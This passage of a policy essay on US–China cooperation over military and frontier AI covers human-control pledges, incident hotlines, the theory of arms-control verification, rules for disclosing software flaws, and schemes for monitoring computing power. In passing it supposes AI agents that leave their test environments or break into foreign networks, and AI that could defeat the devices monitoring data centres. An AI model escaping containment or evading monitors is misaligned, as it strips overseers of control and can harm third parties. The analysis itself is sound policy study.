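The Phalanx gun, which can fire at incoming missiles automatically, would break the first version and comply with the other two. An AI agent that moved through a foreign air-defence network would comply with the third if a general had approved the operation beforehand, even if nobody watched it afterwards. Its compliance with the second would depend on whether switching off a radar counts as a major action. "Involved" is also vague, because it covers both an officer who studies one target for an hour and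 one who approves 200 in a shift.

Beijing has not publicly adopted any of the three. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, with no mention of military decisions. The account attributes the phrase "super intelligence" to Trump and "artificial intelligence" to Xi. Beijing may still accept what Bessent described, because its diplomats have said since 2021 that people should control the relevant weapons. But a general statement about AI would apply equally to chatbots and missile batteries. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported nine days later that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

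If both sides believed a pledge of human control, it would answer Robert Work's question about rivals who hand decisions to fast machines. A commander who trusts that people make the decisions on the other side has less reason to delegate his own to machines. But an expansionist state can make this pledge as easily as it can call its research "defensive", and outsiders cannot see whether a person or a machine made a decision.

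The pledge could still help inside each government. An American officer who objected when Hegseth's monthly board waived a testing rule could now cite the president's pledge, and a PLA officer with a similar objection could cite Xi's. This effect is small and depends on officers being willing to object, but it does not require either country to trust the other.

### What an incident channel would need

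Washington and Beijing have agreed to have a channel, and others have tried to design one. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body modelled on the maritime consultations. Their paper, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, gives the body four jobs, which are easiest to explain with a case like the one at Hugging Face.

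First the two sides would agree on what counts as an incident, including whether an AI agent that leaves its test environment but does no damage qualifies. They would then share routine information about risks, accidents and domestic rules, so that each knew how the other's laboratories tested dangerous models. If AI agents broke into a foreign company, an agreed procedure would specify who called whom, how soon and with what details. Afterwards, officials would meet to review what had happened, much as the American and Soviet navies did every year after 1972.

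Godek and Elmgren propose subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity staff on both the military and civilian sides. Including company representatives would address a serious weakness of the present arrangement, because the people who know first about a runaway agent work for a company. Godek and Elmgren would also adapt the existing defence channels to deal with military AI in the physical world.

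*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, proposes an even narrower channel. Participation would be voluntary, and officials would use the line regularly in normal times so that it would work during an incident. It would cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, misuse by non-state groups and accidental cross-border effects. Governments would handle clearly hostile acts by states through other channels.

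That last rule makes agreement easier, but it also excludes most of what frightens the two governments. The channel would not cover Volt Typhoon's intrusions, the Chinese accusation about the National Time Service Center, counter-AI research, the PLA's purchases or any American plan to sabotage a data centre. It would help with incidents in which nobody meant harm, while both sides kept preparing for deliberate ones.

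### Will anyone answer?

The most common objection to these arrangements is that they bind no one. Lonergan accepts this. She writes that the dialogue and the channel have no means of enforcement and would not slow either country's AI work or change the balance between them. She argues that they should be judged as confidence-building measures, meant to reduce the risk of accidental escalation, and not as arms control. This is a good defence of the measures, but the risks from the AI work itself would remain and still need attention.

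A more damaging objection is that Beijing treats communication as a favour it can withdraw. Besides cancelling the maritime talks in 2022, it suspended nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese officials have compared crisis arrangements to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. They suspect that Washington wants safer encounters so that it can keep sending ships and aircraft close to China. Some in Beijing may likewise think that an AI incident channel would make the United States more comfortable taking risks.

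Godek and Elmgren reply that the two countries can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and each side benefits. The record since 1998 supports this only partly, because the maritime talks met all these conditions for long periods and Beijing still suspended them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggests keeping export controls and formal regulation out of the talks, and discussing red lines only after the two sides have rebuilt some trust. A small test came in November 2026, when the United States tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing objected strongly but did not cancel.

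Hotlines between the two countries have gone unanswered in past crises. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. A commentary published after the 2024 talks in China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based forum for Chinese and American writers, used this history to question the value of an AI hotline. Its author expected more from conversations outside government.

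Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre, told The Straits Times that an AI channel would not require the two countries to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities. Named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help both sides establish facts early, when miscalculation is most likely. He is right that shared vulnerability is a better basis for a channel than friendship, but it was not enough after the 2001 collision, when Chinese officials did not answer the telephone, probably because none wanted to speak before the leadership had decided what to say.

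Technical notices might avoid some of this difficulty. An engineer can send the address of a compromised server without apologising or assigning blame, and the recipient can act on it without replying. But Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubts that the two sides would use the channel well. He told the same newspaper that companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage, and he also noted that the private sector had no role.

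The two bureaucracies may be as much of an obstacle as the politics. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has a single institution that can test models, speak for the security services, understand the industry and reach the top leadership. A Chinese ministry that receives an alert may need both someone who can tell a software bug from a weapon and someone who can stop the army from responding. At present these people work in different organisations that seldom talk to each other.

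Even a channel that both sides always answered could not repair relations if their wider policies worked against it. The Tsinghua centre warned that competition would overshadow the AI dialogue unless both governments brought their policies closer to their stated goals. A Chinese official who receives a helpful notice about a runaway agent and reads about American "dominance" the same day will probably give more weight to the talk of dominance.

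### Wider agreements

Multilateral efforts have moved more slowly, partly because Washington and Beijing prefer different forums. Guo Jiakun said in September that China wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The United States has preferred declarations among willing countries. More than 50 have endorsed its 2023 declaration on responsible military use of AI, but China has not. When the United States and nine other countries signed a new declaration on AI in November 2026, China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" circles, the Chinese outlet Jiemian reported.

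The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, but the scientific panel and global dialogue on AI that it created the following year cover only non-military uses. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade without producing a treaty. Many countries attend a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, but support for them has declined. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

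The leaders of the United States, China and Russia signed a joint declaration in Shenzhen. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they said that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it. Vladimir Putin said the statement had no ambitious goals and would not force any country to comply.

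## What each side could show the other: disclosure and verification

Hotlines and incident notices help a government interpret something it has already noticed, but they don't help it check a rival's claim that a research programme is defensive. A government that fears its rival won't take that claim on trust. *Verification* means the ways one party can check that another is keeping a commitment. Washington and Beijing have announced no such measures for AI. The technology for verification is immature, and an older obstacle is that what a state shows inspectors could also help a rival attack it.

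### Why states refuse inspectors

Two states that arm against each other often end up in about the same position but poorer, so both would gain from an agreement to stop. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse such agreements because inspectors would learn too much. A state could remove the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation, by letting foreigners look wherever they liked. But someone who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

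To illustrate their model with invented numbers, suppose a year of secret work costs a state 2 and has a one in ten chance of producing a weapon worth 100 to it, for an expected gain of 8. If inspectors catch the state, or the weapon works and everyone sees it, the state loses the benefits of the agreement, worth 20. Once inspectors would catch it a third of the time, the agreement would end in four cases out of ten. The expected loss would then be 8, so the state no longer gains from cheating.

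But the inspectors' visits also help their own government plan an attack. If that government would be tempted to attack once the chance of detection passed 25 per cent, no level of inspection would be both strict enough to deter cheating and loose enough to be safe. If the visits revealed less, so that the temptation began only at 50 per cent, any chance of detection between a third and a half would work.

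AI could make cheating harder to deter by speeding up secret work. If it raised a cheater's yearly chance of success from one in ten to one in five, inspectors would have to catch cheaters nearly nine times in ten to deter them.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They attribute this to Saddam Hussein's belief that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow him. American intelligence agencies presumed that Iraq was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. The inspectors would have found no weapons, although Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

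The naval limits of 1922 did not need inspections because spies could count battleships. Limits on armies and air forces between the wars would have needed them. France insisted on inspections, and Britain resisted because they might have exposed its military weaknesses.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for a state that controls its press and keeps sensitive work in military hands, because inspectors there could come across more secrets. That description fits China better than the United States. But the difference shrinks as American laboratories do more work for the military and intelligence agencies, because an inspector in a commercial data centre might then learn about that work too.

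### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, apply the same reasoning to technologies. They ask how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, much as Kot asked about chips, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. The more widely a technology is used, the more an inspector learns about things the agreement does not cover. They sorted 24 technologies by these two criteria and compared the results with the record of arms control.

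| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: agreed limits | Warships: agreed limits that spies could check |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear fuel: agreed limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Governments tolerate nuclear inspections partly because an inspector at a uranium plant learns little about the country's tanks. Anti-satellite weapons were much harder to limit. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Three rounds of US–Soviet talks, beginning in 1978, failed. Soviet negotiators wanted any ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said the shuttle was not a weapon but could not find an acceptable way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress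 that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban might reveal too much about other American space systems.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the bottom-right box, which they call a "dead zone". Any sign of military purpose would be deep inside the software, and a government that opened one system to inspectors might expose many others built the same way. They base this forecast on older technologies rather than on a test of AI, and some AI weapons, such as short-range coastal drones, are easier to classify.

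Technologies can also move from one category to another. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

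Governments could separate military from civilian AI in a similar way. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) advises states to keep AI facilities away from advanced military hardware so that later inspections would be less risky. The US and Chinese militaries are currently reducing this separation by bringing commercial models into military networks.

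### Published doctrine and review rules

Publishing a rule is the easiest form of disclosure. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before the armed forces use them.

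A Chinese officer can learn from the directive who is responsible for such weapons and that the United States has no general ban on them, but not which weapons the reviewers approved, what the tests found or how often the deputy secretary waived a review for urgent military need. An American official could also get round the rule without breaking it, because much depends on which weapons count as autonomous. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what the term means.

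China has published a definition but no comparable review procedure. In a paper for the 2018 Geneva talks, its diplomats listed the features of the weapons that concerned them, including a complete absence of human control and no way to stop the weapon once it starts. A drone that its operators could switch off would fall outside this definition, so China could build almost any autonomous weapon without contradicting the paper.

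A rival will read such rules alongside everything else a government does. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance issued two months after Hegseth proposed the new command. A Chinese planner would probably learn more about American intentions from the command's budget and equipment than from the directive. The directive is still worth having, because Beijing would notice if Washington repealed it.

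### Joint tests of reliability

Washington and Beijing could also test AI together. For example, to find out how often image-recognition software mistakes a bus for a missile launcher in fog, the two armies could agree on a set of pictures, run their own software on them and compare the error rates. Each would learn whether the other takes reliability seriously. A commander who knew that the other side's software was error-prone might also wait for a second source before reacting to its behaviour.

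The same figures would help anyone working on counter-AI, since an army that learns that fog causes errors in its opponent's software knows when to attack. Armies would therefore prefer to share methods, or to test commercial software that resembles what they use. A government could cheat by bringing a better model than the one it deploys or by training its model on the test pictures. The results would also not cover undisclosed systems.

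*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises Jeffrey Ding's study of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that complex safety technology was harder to share because the engineers had to work closely together and each side risked exposing secrets. Simple advice needs less trust. On this evidence, the two sides could realistically share a test method but not work together on the safeguards inside a weapon.

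Technical methods can solve part of the secrecy problem. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined inspected a program together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without showing each other the data. The method uses *confidential computing*, a feature of some chips that lets a program work on data its operators cannot read. Harack thinks it could work at scale now for commercial models, but warns against relying on it to protect state secrets if the United States or China seriously tried to break it.

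Safer AI could also encourage governments to use more of it. Hatz cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety sometimes raises the overall risk, because competitors then deploy immature systems sooner. An expansionist state wants reliable weapons as much as any other state does, so a state's willingness to test its weapons is weak evidence of what it wants them for.

### A pledge to leave nuclear command systems alone

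Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where states cannot limit a technology, they might limit what they do with it. The most valuable such limit would be a promise not to attack the networks through which leaders receive warning of nuclear attack and give orders to their forces. If AI tools can get into military networks quickly, each side has more reason to fear losing the ability to retaliate, a fear that the Chinese experts in the CSET study expressed.

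A state can make such a pledge without disclosing anything. Neither government would let foreigners search its nuclear networks for hidden intruders, because the search would show them where to break in. A state could sign and secretly plant software anyway, or claim that its intrusion was only spying. It might also break the pledge by accident. Some satellites and radars warn of both nuclear and conventional missiles, so an army that blinded a radar to protect its aircraft might also cut off the other side's warning of a nuclear attack.

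The pledge would still give both governments a clear rule, much as the 2015 promise on commercial hacking did. If Beijing found American software in its launch network, Washington could not call it normal espionage without admitting a breach. The pledge would also give the commander of a hacking unit a reason to refuse a risky target.

An expansionist state would probably sign the pledge, and might even comply, because a state that wants Taiwan does not want a nuclear war over it. American strategists who hope to limit the damage of a nuclear war by disabling enemy launchers might be more reluctant, whatever their wider aims. The pledge is a good idea for reducing danger, but willingness to sign it is a poor guide to a state's aims.

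### Two rules for software flaws

Both governments already have public rules for software flaws. The White House published the American procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in 2017. An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a board that includes the Pentagon, the CIA, and departments such as Commerce and Homeland Security. The board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence against the harm it could do to American companies and the public. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government aims to tell the maker within seven working days. If the board keeps it secret, it reviews the decision every year. Flaws the government obtained under confidentiality agreements, for example from a private seller, can be exempt from the process.

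US officials have released a few figures on the security flaws they disclose. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its own review. For fiscal 2023 the government reported 39 disclosures, ten of which were for flaws it had kept secret in earlier years. It did not say how many flaws it was still keeping secret.

An agency can disclose a high percentage of the flaws it finds while keeping the ones that matter most. The NSA reportedly used one Windows flaw for about five years before a group stole and published its tool for exploiting it. In 2017 North Korean hackers used that tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. An agency that reported nine minor flaws and kept that one could truthfully claim a disclosure rate of 90 per cent.

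Since September 2021, China has required companies to report security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. Companies must also fix the flaws promptly, and may not share unpublished ones with foreigners other than the product's maker. The ministry presents the rule as a way to speed up repairs, but it has published no procedure that would stop the state from using a flaw before the repair is ready.

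Alibaba's experience shows that the ministry expects companies to report flaws to the government as well as to the software's maintainers. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging tool used in programs worldwide, and told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains the tool. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government.

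In 2023, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the flaw reports the ministry receives are passed to other organisations. One is an office of the Ministry of State Security, which runs much of China's foreign hacking. Microsoft had already suggested that the rule helped to explain why Chinese hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. The hackers also had other sources of flaws, so the timing suggests a link but doesn't prove one.

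An American planner will see the Chinese rule as a way to supply attackers with software flaws, but a government that feared attack would also want early warning of flaws in its power stations. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to notify authorities within 24 hours, though only about flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The Chinese rule is more worrying because it also covers unexploited flaws and its known recipients include spies.

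A Chinese planner will notice that the American government decides whether to disclose flaws in products the whole world uses, and that it admits to keeping some secret. The procedure shows more restraint than the Chinese rule, since officials who want a flaw fixed have a vote. But an expansionist state could run the same procedure and let its intelligence agencies win every important argument.

AI puts both systems under strain. By late May 2026, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, more than 13 times as many as the American government disclosed in all of fiscal 2023. A board of officials cannot debate thousands of flaws one at a time. Flaws that an American company finds itself do not go through the board, whereas a Chinese company whose AI finds a flaw in its own product must report it to the ministry within two days.

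Each government could show more without abandoning its system. Washington could publish how many flaws it keeps secret and how long it has kept them, without describing any. Beijing could bar its intelligence agencies from seeing reports of flaws until a fix is available. Neither could easily prove that it had complied. A stronger step would be for each to report serious flaws directly to the other country's manufacturers. A government could cheat by handing over only minor flaws, or ones about to become useless, but the recipient's engineers could judge their quality.

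### Declaring and checking computing power

When asked about pausing dangerous AI work, Vice-President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes the remark to explain why someone would want to monitor a data centre. Researchers working on verification have concentrated on computing power because advanced chips are physical objects and training a leading model takes large numbers of them.

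*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that a company did the computing it declared, that this computing followed the rules, that the same chips did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A careful cheat will choose the weakest check, so if inspectors would catch a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only three times in ten, the whole system would catch that cheat about three times in ten.

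Suppose the two governments agreed not to train large models on material about attacking power grids. Under one design that Harack and colleagues describe, devices on a Chinese data centre's network cables would record hashes, the short codes that Anthropic used to prove what it knew about unpatched flaws. Later the Chinese operator would bring the real data and programs to a neutral data centre that both governments had built and guarded. Computers there would confirm that the hashes matched, test the material and report only whether it passed, without revealing the model to the Americans or the test to the operator.

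The declarations would reveal where the large data centres are and whether their declared work obeyed the rule, but not how the models work. Baker and colleagues concede that an enemy could use the locations as a list of targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The objection is stronger when strategists openly discuss striking data centres, though the largest are already visible from space.

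Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, so that a cheat who defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features inside AI chips | The chip keeps a record of its own work | Partial; some chips have the basic features | The maker or owner may have tampered with the chip |
| Network taps | Devices copy the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs development; may fit existing data centres | Both sides must trust the device |
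| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the power used with the declared work and repeat samples of it | Needs development | Data designed to fool the repeat test |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Nearly ready | A few loyal accomplices |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Nearly ready | People who lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Each side spies on the other | In use | Others cannot easily check the evidence |

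Estimates of the time needed to set up verification vary with the layer. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, and that a few years of serious work could make rules for data centres verifiable. They expect new features inside chips to take several years to spread. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such features and another four years to install enough of them, a total of five and a half to eight years.

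These estimates assume that governments want the system to exist. Baker et al. and Harack et al. also wrote before Mythos, and an AI that finds flaws in every major operating system may also find them in monitoring devices. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could also guide evaders.

The timing of cheating matters because chips keep improving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which the leading country stops advancing but both countries keep adding computing power. A country that cheats late in the pause has more chips, so it catches up with the leader sooner and leaves its rival less time to respond. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it starts when the pause begins, but fewer than six if it starts two years later.

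Catching a cheat in time therefore requires closer and more expensive monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to about 32 months. Doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan took many of the inputs from a scenario rather than estimating them for the United States and China, so the direction of the result deserves more confidence than the dates. The result still gives both governments a reason to develop cheap monitoring before they need it.

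Even a perfect system of this kind would miss much of the offensive AI work that frightens Washington and Beijing. Baker and colleagues cover computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. A state could pass the inspection and then use far fewer chips to train the approved model to attack power grids. Counter-AI research may need even fewer chips. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules for AI weapons to remain limited even after five years' effort. They think robust agreements on making cyber weapons are infeasible because states can build the weapons in secret.

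Checks on computing power are better suited to easing the fear that one side will secretly build superintelligence. If Beijing and Washington could each confirm that the other had no such project under way, they would have less reason to sabotage each other's data centres.

### Which offers would an expansionist state refuse?

Kydd argued that a concession is evidence of a state's intent only if an expansionist state would be unlikely to make it. By that standard, the offers that are easiest to make are the least informative.

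| Offer, from most to least revealing | Would an expansionist refuse? |
|---|---|
| Inspections of large data centres, including a search for hidden ones | Usually, if it was counting on a secret lead |
| Regular reports of serious flaws to the rival's manufacturers | Probably, since it would lose ways into their systems; it might offer minor flaws instead |
| Joint tests of AI that the armed forces actually use | Sometimes; it might bring a tamer system |
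| A pledge not to attack nuclear command systems | Probably not |
| Publishing doctrine and review rules | No |

The ranking depends on how each government carries out the offer. A data-centre agreement that exempted military sites would rank near the bottom, because an expansionist government could put its secret project in an exempt site.

Refusing inspections is much weaker evidence of a state's intentions than accepting them. Suppose Washington is 60 per cent confident that Beijing is a security seeker, and thinks a security seeker would have a 20 per cent chance of accepting full inspections and an expansionist a 2 per cent chance. If Beijing accepted, Washington's confidence should rise to about 94 per cent. If Beijing refused, it should fall only to about 55 per cent, because most security seekers would refuse too. American hawks would be tempted to treat the refusal as proof of expansionism,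 so a public demand for inspections could leave both sides more suspicious. A private offer would carry less of that risk.

Reporting serious flaws to the other side's manufacturers could begin much sooner than inspections, because it requires neither new technology nor letting foreigners into laboratories. Intelligence agencies in both countries would object to giving up access they had spent money and years acquiring. The strength of their objections would be a fair indication of how much the offer was worth to the other side.
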